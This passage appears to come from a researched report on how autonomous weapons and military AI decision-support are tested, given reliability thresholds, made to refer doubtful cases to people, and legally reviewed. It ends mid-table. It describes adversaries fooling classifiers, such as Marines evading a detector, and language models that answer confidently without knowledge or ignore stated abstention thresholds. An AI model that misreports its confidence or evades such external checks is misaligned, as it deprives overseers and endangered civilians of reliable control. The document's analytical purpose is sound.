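Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a failure. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, points out that operators can in principle check whether a classifier identified a vehicle correctly and retrain it if it did not. It says that language models used for planning and intelligence analysis pose a different challenge. Two planning teams might get different plans from the same software and the same facts, and both plans might be good. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* notes that ordinary AI benchmarks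 use fixed sets of questions. Military decisions are live and uncertain, so these benchmarks don't help much either.

Richard and colleagues think that testers can still support narrower claims if the methods mature. Testers could measure how much an agent's plans vary between runs, restrict it to a defined kind of mission, and have separate software enforce certain limits while it runs. For example, they could test the claim that an agent cannot reassign a unit the commander has locked, whereas the claim that it "plans well" is too broad to test. Richard and colleagues also propose giving evidence an expiry date and making a named person responsible for whatever remains uncertain.

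### Simulation, adversarial testing and monitoring

Simulation can provide far more trials than live testing. A computer might run a million engagements overnight, with every combination of dust, light and traffic that its programmers have included. But this gives the failure rate only in the simulator. To find out whether that rate holds in the real world, testers can reproduce a few hundred live flights in the simulator and check whether it predicts the same failures. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) recommends that test plans specify when testers will use simulation and how they will validate it. Its *Safe and Effective* (2025) calls for common, validated simulation tools across the Pentagon in place of ad hoc ones, and warns that technical measures may not correspond to performance in operations. Simulation is probably most useful for finding the conditions in which a weapon performs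 poorly, so that testers can use their expensive live trials there.

A simulation cannot reveal a trick that its programmers did not think of. In the book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts how engineers from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days training a system to detect people by having Marines walk around it. On the seventh day, they challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

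In adversarial testing, people deliberately try to make a system fail. The results can't be used to estimate a failure rate as ordinary trials can, because an enemy does not choose situations at random. A classifier that fails on one vehicle in 10,000 in ordinary traffic may fail every time once an enemy finds a paint pattern that fools it. A better measure is how hard the trick was to find and use. If it took a team six months and a copy of the software, the weapon may be safe for a while, but if it took only a cardboard box, anyone could do it. The U.S. Department of Defense requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", but one team's failure to break a weapon does not show that an enemy would also fail.

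Monitoring a system after it is fielded provides evidence from real conditions, but the evidence arrives slowly. Suppose an enemy changes its camouflage, and a weapon's failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The next 100 engagements still have a 37 per cent chance of passing without a failure, and in most other cases the first sign will be a wrong strike. Someone also has to discover that the strike was wrong, which may take weeks if the army does not hold the ground. Monitors should therefore watch for earlier signs, such as more attacks broken off, more disagreement between sensors, or scenes unlike those in the training data. Methods for monitoring agents are less mature. Richard and colleagues found that current practice is better at detecting changes in the data than changes in an agent's behaviour.

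### No worse than a human

Tests can estimate a failure rate, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the weapon can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers, and that the state that wants to use it must prove this. Heller expects that machines may meet the standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

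Like Arkin's case for the ethical governor, Heller's argument is about consequences, since refusing a machine that would kill fewer civilians means more civilians die. NSCAI, a US government commission, also saw this possibility. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* says that more accurate target recognition could reduce misidentification. To critics who say that testing can't cover every battlefield situation, Heller replies that training soldiers can't either. No exercise can recreate the fear of death, which distorts soldiers' decisions, but a machine's training doesn't need to.

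That reply is sound but incomplete, because machines need other kinds of realism, including dust, damaged sensors and an enemy who has studied them. Soldiers' mistakes are also more varied, whereas a thousand copies of one program may all make the same mistake.

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) distinguishes two meanings of "as good as a human" for machines that must recognise surrender. A machine could match how soldiers actually perform, including their occasional negligence, or how they perform when they make every reasonable effort. People who judge by consequences should accept the lower standard, since any machine that exceeds it saves lives. Those who think that soldiers owe a duty to each person who surrenders should ask for at least the higher one, because the duty is just as strong when an army sends a machine instead. Sparrow also considers requiring near-perfection,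 on the grounds that surrendered soldiers have a right to complete protection and machines have no obvious upper limit. Sparrow accepts that no finite number of trials could establish perfection, so in practice even this standard needs a numerical threshold.

The standard also doesn't account for the number of strikes. If a machine makes half as many mistakes per strike as soldiers do but lets an army carry out five times as many strikes, the army will make two and a half times as many mistakes.

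### Who knows how often humans err?

To apply the human standard, officials need to know how often soldiers attack the wrong target. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to an earlier article by Heller, Bo (2025) asks how anyone can compare systems with soldiers when those statistics are lacking and militaries are secretive. Heller points to psychological experiments, figures on misidentification in Iraq and Afghanistan, and extensive records of how accurately soldiers shoot. The shooting records help only in part, because a soldier can shoot accurately at the wrong person.

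The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) expects weapons that use AI to share self-driving cars' reliability problems, such as hidden failure modes and poor handling of uncertainty, and favours strict testing over bans. Self-driving cars can be compared with a human baseline. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so by the formula above a manufacturer would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars do no worse. Attacks often lack a public baseline, because neither the number of mistakes soldiers have made nor the number of occasions on which they could have made one is published.

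Collecting the data would take a lot of work. Suppose soldiers choose the wrong target in 2 per cent of engagements of a certain kind and a machine does so in 1 per cent. Researchers would need about 2,300 engagements by soldiers and 2,300 by the machine to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also have to establish what every target really was.

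*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* suggests comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use conventional ones, because a weapon's reliability depends partly on its crew. Bo is much more sceptical of autonomous weapons, but also argues that human and machine errors are hard to separate and that analysts should study the errors the two make together. An army could make the comparison in exercises by randomly assigning crews to conventional or autonomous weapons, giving them the same scenarios, and counting wrong strikes and missed targets. Because nobody in an exercise fears for their life, the results might make the crews with the most dangerous work look more reliable than they would be in combat.

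### A fixed ceiling

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject human performance as a measure. They argue that AI systems fail differently from humans and less predictably, so engineers should judge them like other safety-critical technology, against thresholds that society has set. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis in the nuclear industry, who held that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and let others decide whether it is acceptable. They fear that AI companies are now making that decision.

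Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year per 10,000 people. Applied to a weapon, such a limit would cap total deaths however often the weapon was used. In a district of 100,000 people, it would allow ten deaths a year. If each wrong strike killed one resident, a weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would reach the limit after about 10,000 engagements in a year, and the army would then have to stop or find a better weapon.

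The comparison with nuclear plants is awkward, however, because people who live near a plant share in the electricity and can vote for the government that regulates it, while the civilians a weapon endangers usually live in another country and have no say in the threshold. A ceiling on errors can also do harm if it excludes a machine that errs less often than the soldiers it would replace. Suppose the limit is one error in 1,000 engagements. A machine that errs once in 200 would be barred, and the job would be left to soldiers who err once in 50, four times as often.

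### As low as practicable

British safety law instead requires an operator to reduce a risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", which means until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a $100,000 munition errs once in 200 engagements, and a $2,000 sensor would halve its error rate. The army would have to add the sensor, even if the munition's error rate was already lower than that of soldiers and below every ceiling. The duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons supports a similar requirement. The British test is weak because what counts as practicable depends heavily on who is judging, and a government that is losing a war will judge very few risk reductions to be practicable.

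Officials could combine these standards by refusing any weapon that does worse than the people and weapons it would replace, limiting the expected number of wrong strikes over a whole campaign, and requiring every improvement that costs little relative to the harm it prevents. The human comparison then serves as a minimum. The forum post *Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means* likewise calls human performance "a baseline, not a standard".

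Khlaaf argues that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable for decision support, since automation bias is likely to affect the person checking its output. How far human review can make up for less reliable software depends on the share of errors the reviewers catch. If they catch 80 per cent, the software can make five times as many errors as an unsupervised weapon for the same number of wrong strikes. If they catch 20 per cent, it can make only a quarter more. An army that has not measured how many errors its reviewers catch therefore has no basis for accepting lower reliability in decision-support software.

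### Has any state published a number?

No state appears to have published a numerical minimum for the reliability of autonomous weapons in general, though individual programmes may have secret ones. Bo found no agreement among states in 2025 on the accuracy they should require, or on whether an error rate of 50 or 70 per cent would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate. The US directive gives no figure but calls for testing to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, would require continuous monitoring and realistic testing, including under adversarial conditions "where feasible". Its testing requirements contain no figure. According to the ICRC, the UN experts' July 2026 draft required testing in "realistic and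 variable" environments and functions that are "adequately predictable and reliable". The draft did not define "adequately", and diplomats removed the reference to reliability before they adopted the text.

States have agreed on maximum failure rates before, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1996 version of its protocol on mines requires that no more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and that no more than one in 1,000 still work as mines after 120 days. Those figures were easier to agree on because a mine either works or does not, and testers can lay a few thousand and count the failures. How often an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong vehicle depends much more on the place and the enemy, so a single limit for all such weapons would mean little. A limit for one type of weapon in a stated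 setting would be more useful. Publishing it would not show an enemy how to cause the failure, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it.

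## When should a system hand a case back to a person?

A published failure rate would still be an average. Suppose a munition's software misidentifies one of 900 vehicles in clear air and nine of 100 in blowing dust. Its error rate is 1 per cent overall, but about 0.1 per cent in clear air and 9 per cent in dust. An army that knows only the average will trust the software far too much in dust. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* makes the general point that in safety-critical uses, estimating when a model errs can be as important as its average performance.

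Referral means passing doubtful cases to a person. For each case, the software estimates how likely its best answer is to be right, and acts on that answer if the estimate is above a threshold that people set beforehand. Otherwise it either abstains, which means giving no answer, or refers the case to a person. The difference matters only if someone is available to take the case, since a drone abstaining with nobody available has the same effect as a decision not to fire. Decision-support software sends every recommendation to a person anyway, but staff can use the same method to choose which ones to check for twenty minutes rather than two.

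### Chow's rule

While studying machines that read printed characters, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out where to set the threshold for handing a case back. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to each type of error, to rejecting a character (declining to identify it) and to recognising it correctly. In 1970 Chow described the general trade-off between errors and rejections, and engineers still start from the resulting rule.

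Let p be the probability that the software's answer is wrong in this case, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a referral. Acting has an expected cost of p × E, while referring costs R. The system should therefore refer when

p × E > R, or p > R / E

If an error does 50 times as much harm as a referral, the system should refer every case with more than a 2 per cent chance of error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the harm from referral vary from case to case. This suits war, because asking a person about a parked lorry takes a few minutes, whereas the delay in asking about an approaching missile may mean losing the ship.

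R also has to include the chance that the person gets the case wrong. If that chance is h, and the work and delay add D, then R = h × E + D. The rule becomes p > h + D / E, so a system should never hand over a case that it would handle better than the person.

### A thousand cases

Suppose, again with invented figures, that software sorting 1,000 vehicles into targets and non-targets would make 30 errors on its own. It keeps the 800 cases with the highest confidence and makes 4 errors on them. It refers the other 200, on which it would have made 26 errors, to human reviewers. If the reviewers err on 8 per cent of those, they make 16 errors, and the total falls from 30 to 20. If they err on 13 per cent, they make 26 errors, and the total is 30, the same as without any review.

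Other thresholds would give other totals. The table assumes that reviewers err equally often on all the cases they receive.

| Cases referred | Software's errors on the cases it keeps | Total if reviewers err on 8% | Total if reviewers err on 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 13 | 21 | 26 |
| 200 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 300 | 2 | 26 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 80 | 130 |

With the better reviewers, referring 200 cases gives the fewest errors, but the second hundred prevents only one additional error. At 20 minutes per case, preventing that error takes about 33 hours of work. An army would probably spend that time to avoid a wrong strike, but not to correct a mistake in a photo archive. Referring a third hundred would add six errors, because the reviewers would get 8 of those cases wrong and the software only 2. With the weaker reviewers, referring only the hardest hundred is best.

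The reviewers' error rate has to be measured on the referred cases, because those are the hard ones. Reviewers who err on 3 per cent of ordinary pictures may well err on 13 per cent of dusty ones, since dust hides a vehicle's features from people too. Automation bias can raise the rate further if reviewers see the software's tentative answer first.

### When one error costs more than the other

The basic rule for referring cases to a person treats all errors as equally serious. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for a yes-or-no question, where c is the penalty for a referral divided by the penalty for an error. The software answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and refers the case otherwise. If c is 0.2, it answers yes above 80 per cent and no below 20 per cent.

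Firing at the wrong thing and wrongly leaving a real target or threat alone are seldom equally bad. Let A be the loss from the first error, M the loss from the second, R the loss from asking a person, and q the probability that the object is what the weapon is looking for. The expected loss is (1 − q) × A for firing, q × M for holding fire, and R for asking. Asking has the lowest expected loss when q is between R / M and 1 − R / A. The loss values below are invented.

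| | Drone looking for a launcher to attack | Ship's gun facing a possible missile |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of firing at the wrong thing (A) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of wrongly holding fire (M) | 20 | 1,000 |
| Cost of asking (R) | 1 | 200 |
| Fire without asking if q is above | 99.9% | 80% |
| Hold fire without asking if q is below | 5% | 20% |

The drone should refer nearly everything that might be a launcher to a person. The gun should do so over a much narrower range of probabilities, because every second of delay brings the missile closer. If the harm to the ship from the delay were 500 or more, that range would disappear, and the gun should fire whenever a missile was more likely than not.

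Nobody can measure these values, so whoever sets them has to make a judgement, like someone filling in the damage table of Arkin's ethical governor. The law also limits the choice. A low value for A would lower the drone's threshold, but it would not excuse attackers who skipped a feasible check.

### What to do if nobody answers

A system that hands a case back to a person also needs a default for when no answer comes. For an attack, the default should be to hold fire. A target such as a missile launcher may then escape, and the harm can be serious if it is about to fire at a city, but staff can usually look for it again. In missile defence, waiting for an answer can mean that the incoming missile hits.

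In January 2024 a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites preliminary reports suggesting that the defenders may have mistaken it for an American drone returning to base. Forces also mistake friendly aircraft for enemy ones. *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* (Ryan) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American fighters by mistake during Iranian missile and drone attacks in March 2026. All six crew members survived. *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* (Israel National News) summarises a Wall Street Journal account that attributes the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 that fired three missiles. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another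 U.S. aircraft", according to a military statement quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026).

Firing by default therefore isn't safe in defence either. A navy can make it safer by switching on the automatic mode only when an attack is likely. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend crewed ships or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target only objects, not people.

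Stopping a system is not always safe. For example, a drone could crash if someone switched it off over a town. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the safest fallback depends on the machine and its task. It might be a controlled retreat or setting down a load.

### Calibration

Chow's rule gives the best result only if the software's probability estimates are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that a single threshold does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. But the estimates need not be exact everywhere. With a threshold of 80 per cent, for example, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 88 or 96.

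Software is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Engineers can often achieve this by comparing its scores with known outcomes and adjusting the scores. But calibration is measured across groups of cases, so a program can be calibrated without distinguishing one case from another. A program that gave every vehicle in a district a 1 per cent chance of being a launcher would be perfectly calibrated if 1 per cent were launchers, but it would be useless for choosing which cases to refer to a person.

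Calibration also holds only while new cases resemble those used for the correction. If most of the targets withdraw overnight, as in the earlier example of the drone and its false alarms, a confidence of 49 per cent that was accurate in the evening will be badly wrong by morning.

High thresholds are hard to check in any case, because testers would need nearly 3,000 error-free cases to confirm one of 99.9 per cent.

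### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a list of possible answers, and guarantees how often the list contains the true one. The usual version works like this:

1. Engineers set aside 99 labelled pictures that the software did not learn from. For each, they calculate a misfit score, such as 1 minus the probability the software gave to the correct label.
2. They rank the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
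3. For a new picture, the software lists every label with a misfit of 0.7 or less, meaning every label to which it gives a probability of at least 30 per cent.
4. If the list has one label, the system may act on it. If the list has several labels or none, the system refers the case.

When a vehicle scores 94 per cent for "launcher", the system lists only that label. It lists both labels and sends the case to a person when a vehicle scores 65 per cent for "launcher" and 33 per cent for "tanker". *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) applies the same scheme to passport-style photographs, accepting or rejecting those with a single label and asking for a retake of the rest.

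If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its misfit score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the correct label. This argument works for any classifier, however bad, and doesn't require knowing how the classifier works.

The 90 per cent applies to all lists together, including the long ones on which the system does not act. In a 2026 study of predicting premature births, *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, the lists contained the true outcome close to 90 per cent of the time, but 72.7 per cent of them named both possible outcomes and so could not be wrong. All the errors were therefore among the 27.3 per cent that named one outcome. If coverage was exactly 90 per cent, about 37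 per cent of these definite answers were wrong (10 / 27.3). An officer who heard "90 per cent guaranteed" and acted on the definite answers would be seriously misled.

The guarantee can also hide poor performance on rare classes, just as a program that never flags anything can be 99 per cent accurate when targets are rare. To prevent this, both of those studies used class-conditional methods, which calculate a separate cut-off for each class. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) compares conformal prediction with simpler rules whose thresholds reached 95 per cent accuracy on past cases, and points out that this does not guarantee the same accuracy on new ones.

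### What a new setting or an enemy does to the guarantee

The proof assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, which means that the new case could have been any of the old ones, as if someone had shuffled them all together. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) says that violations of this assumption are "all too common" and that the lists can then be misleading. Violations are almost certain in war. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) mentions changes in the environment as a conflict goes on and new uniforms that confuse the recognition of combatants.

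Researchers have found partial fixes. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, limit the loss of coverage when the change is bounded, but their method produces longer lists, which for a weapon would mean more referrals to a person. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that a method by Gibbs and Candès still guarantees coverage on average over a long stream of cases, even if the change can be of any size. A system could meet that average and still fail disastrously on one day in ten. The method also adjusts itself by learning which answers were right, and after a strike that information may arrive weeks late or never.

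An enemy deliberately breaks the assumption by choosing the cases most likely to fool the software. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, tampered with the calibration pictures as well, and found that a suitable strength of tampering kept coverage close to its target over a range of later attacks. This helps against small alterations of a known kind, but a commander cannot assume that the enemy will stay within the range the engineers tested.

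### Unfamiliar inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to refer a doubtful case to a person. Ambiguity rejection is for cases where the evidence fits two answers, such as a blurred vehicle that could be a tanker or a launcher. Novelty rejection is for cases unlike anything the software was trained on, such as an ice-cream van full of stretchers. The software may still label the van with great confidence, because a classifier divides its confidence only among the labels it has.

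Engineers therefore add a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Many flag a picture if the classifier is uncertain about it or if its internal features lie far from those of the training pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither sign measures unfamiliarity. A familiar vehicle in bad light can produce high uncertainty, and an unfamiliar one can have features close to those of a known type. Li, Lu and colleagues found that larger models and more training data did not solve the problem.

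A detector that flags unfamiliar pictures offers only a weak guarantee. Testers can set it to flag no more than, say, 5 per cent of familiar pictures, provided that those it sees in use resemble the ones used to set it. They can't predict what share of unfamiliar pictures it will catch, because that depends on which ones it encounters. Limits on area and target type give better protection because they reduce the number of unfamiliar things a weapon can encounter.

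### Do language models know when they are wrong?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions with four options. With no way to abstain, the model got 63.7 per cent right. The researchers calibrated its confidence in its answers and found that low confidence went with wrong answers. When they then allowed it to abstain, it did so more often on the questions where its confidence was low, even without instructions about a threshold. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as alternatives such as the difficulty of the question. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result shows that a usable warning signal can exist inside a language model.

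A language model's uncertainty does not always show in its answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that models often give a plausible answer when they lack the relevant knowledge, and that retraining them to admit ignorance can make them too cautious. The paper instead adds a separate check to the finished model, which releases or withholds each answer based on the model's confidence. In the experiments, 75 per cent of the released answers were correct. That is a significant improvement for a search assistant, but an intelligence officer would still receive one false answer in four. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites results from the benchmark AbstentionBench showing that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, fail on unanswerable questions.

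Scoring is part of the problem, because a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise rewards guessing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining loses none. If p is now the chance of being right, a model should answer only when p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k / (1 + k). A penalty of 19 points gives a threshold of 95 per cent. This is Chow's rule again, and a developer could state it in the instructions. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) argues that open language models that sometimes abstain do not necessarily follow a stated threshold. A staff that wants a 95 per cent threshold should enforce it with separate software, as Xu and colleagues do, and check the result against known cases.

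### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold takes no account of who will receive the case. Suppose software has a 10 per cent chance of error on both camouflaged vehicles in daylight and grainy radar images, while the analysts on duty err on 2 per cent of the vehicles and 25 per cent of the radar images. Referring both to the analysts would reduce errors on the vehicles but increase them on the radar images. Learning-to-defer methods train a system on records of people's answers as well as its own, so that it estimates both error rates and refers only the cases that people handle better.

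*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes how the research began with a single expert and now covers several. In one experiment in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), three simulated experts each knew different categories of everyday pictures, and the penalty for consulting an expert was a twentieth of the penalty for an error. The comparison system kept every case in which it was at least 50 per cent confident and sent the rest to an expert at random. The learning system chose experts who were right substantially more often on the cases it sent them.

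Armies would struggle to supply the records, because the system needs each analyst's answers on cases where somebody later established the truth, and staff rotate every few months. Analysts' error rates also change during a shift. An analyst who errs on 8 per cent of hard cases at nine in the morning may err on 13 per cent by midnight, when referral would bring no gain in the example of 1,000 vehicles. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes and cites another 2026 method that accounts for fatigue.

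### Too many referrals

Even perfectly chosen referrals can arrive faster than people can handle them. Suppose three analysts each take 20 minutes per case, so they can handle nine cases an hour, and the system normally refers eight. A dust storm raises this to 20. The backlog grows by 11 cases an hour, and after six hours 66 are waiting. A new case will then wait more than seven hours, by which time the vehicle it concerns has probably gone.

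*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies when language models should pass cases to experts who have a backlog, and *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends setting thresholds by weighing missed detections, false alarms, delay and reviewers' workload against one another. This approach is sensible for office work, but it has a dangerous side effect in targeting. A system that refers fewer cases when its reviewers are busy will decide more cases by itself during the dust storm, when its answers are least reliable.

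When cases arrive faster than people can review them, an attack system should let any case not reviewed in time expire without a strike, and it could stop searching for new targets until the backlog falls. Commanders will lose some valid targets this way. They can reduce the loss by adding reviewers before a surge, but speeding up the reviews would cause more errors and make referral less worthwhile.

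### When the link is cut

Jamming makes it impossible for a system to hand a case back to a person at the moments when an enemy most wants to prevent it. Armed forces have responded in several ways. For example, a Ukrainian Leleka reconnaissance drone flies towards home until it leaves the jammed area and its pilots regain control, according to ArmyInform. This takes extra time but doesn't harm anyone.

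Many Ukrainian attack drones use machine vision to continue to a target their operator has already marked, even after losing contact. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes this as an adaptation to Russian jamming, which stopped drones from reaching their targets. A Business Insider report carried by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN says that the Hornet, a drone with a satellite link, sometimes loses contact simply because it dives steeply. Continuing is reasonable if the link fails three seconds before impact, since the operator could hardly have intervened. After ten minutes without contact, the operator's decision may be badly out of date, so the permission to continue should have a time limit.

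When a drone loses contact, the riskiest response is to let it look for a target by itself. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects that operators will still guide a drone to the target area, where it could search alone if it lost contact. The expert warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight without contact could endanger friendly forces or civilians. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a January 2026 test at a Swedish range, in which a small drone ranked several objects, chose an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it. But the drone stayed connected throughout, with a pilot on standby, so the test shows little about how it would behave without contact.

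The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications failed, the weapon could engage only targets an operator had already chosen. The 2023 version has no such rule and mentions degraded communications only as a possible cause of failure. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, explains that any weapon with an autonomous mode now has to go through review. A drone that began choosing targets when it lost its link would therefore be reviewed, but the directive no longer prohibits that design. The directive's stop-or-ask rule doesn't prohibit it either, because that rule applies only if the weapon cannot finish an engagement within its limits.

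Losing the communications link may reduce what a weapon is allowed to do but must never extend it. This rule would restore most of the old protection. Without it, an enemy could remove human control by jamming the link, and would have good reason to do so near a hospital or a rival's troops. An army that wants a drone to search without a link can still authorise this before launch, with limits on target type, area and time that apply whether or not the link works.

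### Using the log

Referred cases show where the rules are incomplete. *Assured autonomy* recommends logging the system's state, what triggered the escalation, and what the system did and why. For targeting, the log should also record the reviewer's answer, how long the review took and, if it becomes known, what the object was. If 60 of 200 referrals involve tankers in dust, and 58 of those tankers are civilian, staff can bar attacks on tankers in dust instead of having the system refer each one.

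A log of referrals does not include the system's confident mistakes. In the example of 1,000 vehicles, the software made 4 errors among the 800 cases it kept, and no reviewer saw them. Staff should therefore also check a random sample of the cases the software keeps. The sample has to be large, because a sample of 100 from the 800 would have a 59 per cent chance of missing all four errors. For an attack system, staff could do this check on recorded images before the system is used in combat, or in exercises, when a confident mistake does not kill anyone.

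The log is also incomplete. After a strike, investigators may learn what the target was, but if the system held fire and the vehicle drove away, they may never know. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies how a system can use such partial feedback to learn when to abstain. Engineers also shouldn't treat a reviewer's answer as the truth. If reviewers tend to agree with the software, retraining it on their answers will make it more confident in its old mistakes.

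The 2023 directive requires officials to collect data after fielding and to watch for changes that call for new tests, but some projects may not be ready to do this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, in which three of ten officials working on Pentagon AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

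## Who approves these systems, and do the checks work?

Limits, test standards and referral rules protect civilians only if someone checks that a weapon meets them before troops receive it. The oldest such check is the legal review of new weapons. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, any state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

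### Legal review

Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether troops can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge the weapon's normal, intended use, since soldiers can misuse any weapon. Approval can be conditional. For example, they might find the radar-hunting munition in the earlier sample specification lawful over empty farmland but not over a town, and the army would then have to write that limit into its orders.

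Each state reviews its own weapons. No outsider inspects the work, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions does not require a state to publish its reviews. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia and China, but only a small minority have publicly described a standing review procedure. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out the reviews. The United States is not a party, but its forces have reviewed new weapons since 1974. Its Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

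Lawyers can learn most of what they need about a new bullet from its design and a few firing tests. The lawfulness of an autonomous weapon depends much more on how it performs in a particular setting. Lawyers can't determine that by inspecting a neural network, so they need error rates, test conditions and someone to explain both.

Software also changes after the review. Suppose developers update a munition's recognition software every two weeks and a full review takes one team three months. Reviewing all 26 updates in a year would take 78 months of work, so the army would need six and a half teams for a single weapon. If its lawyers review only the original version, the version they approved will soon be out of use.

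A workable compromise is for the lawyers to approve a range of versions instead of a single one. They would specify the permitted target types and settings, and the tests that every update must pass. An update within that range would need only a brief check, but one that added a target type would need a new review. Engineers should compare each update with the version the lawyers examined, because small changes could add up unnoticed if each update were compared only with the previous one. This compromise depends on the tests, which may miss a fault that an update introduces.

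Decision-support software may also need a review, but this is less clear. It is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but Article 36 also covers any "means or method of warfare", and software that proposes which buildings to attack plausibly affects the method. A lawyer who reviewed only the missile that hit the school in Minab would have found nothing wrong with it.

### The American process, step by step

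The United States adds a policy review for some autonomous weapons. If the US Army wanted the radar-hunting munition, the process under the 2023 directive would run as follows:

1. The Army works out whether the munition needs senior review. A working group with members from the policy, legal, testing and other offices will advise on request. If the Army concludes that an exemption applies, it should document this before formal development and again before fielding, but the directive does not name anyone who must confirm the conclusion.
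2. Before formal development, which begins roughly when the preliminary design is complete, three officials must approve the munition: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to non-targets and minimises failures. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review.
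3. The Army develops and tests the munition.
4. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research, and the three officials examine results instead of plans. They verify that tests were realistic, that operators have adequate training, that someone will monitor the munition for changes in its data or surroundings, and that the final legal review is complete.
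5. Commanders must then use the munition in line with its testing and approval. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

The munition needs this review because it chooses the individual radar and is not defending anything. The directive exempts four classes of weapon:

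| Exempt class | Example | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | A Switchblade flying to a target its operator picked | No mode in which it is meant to work autonomously |
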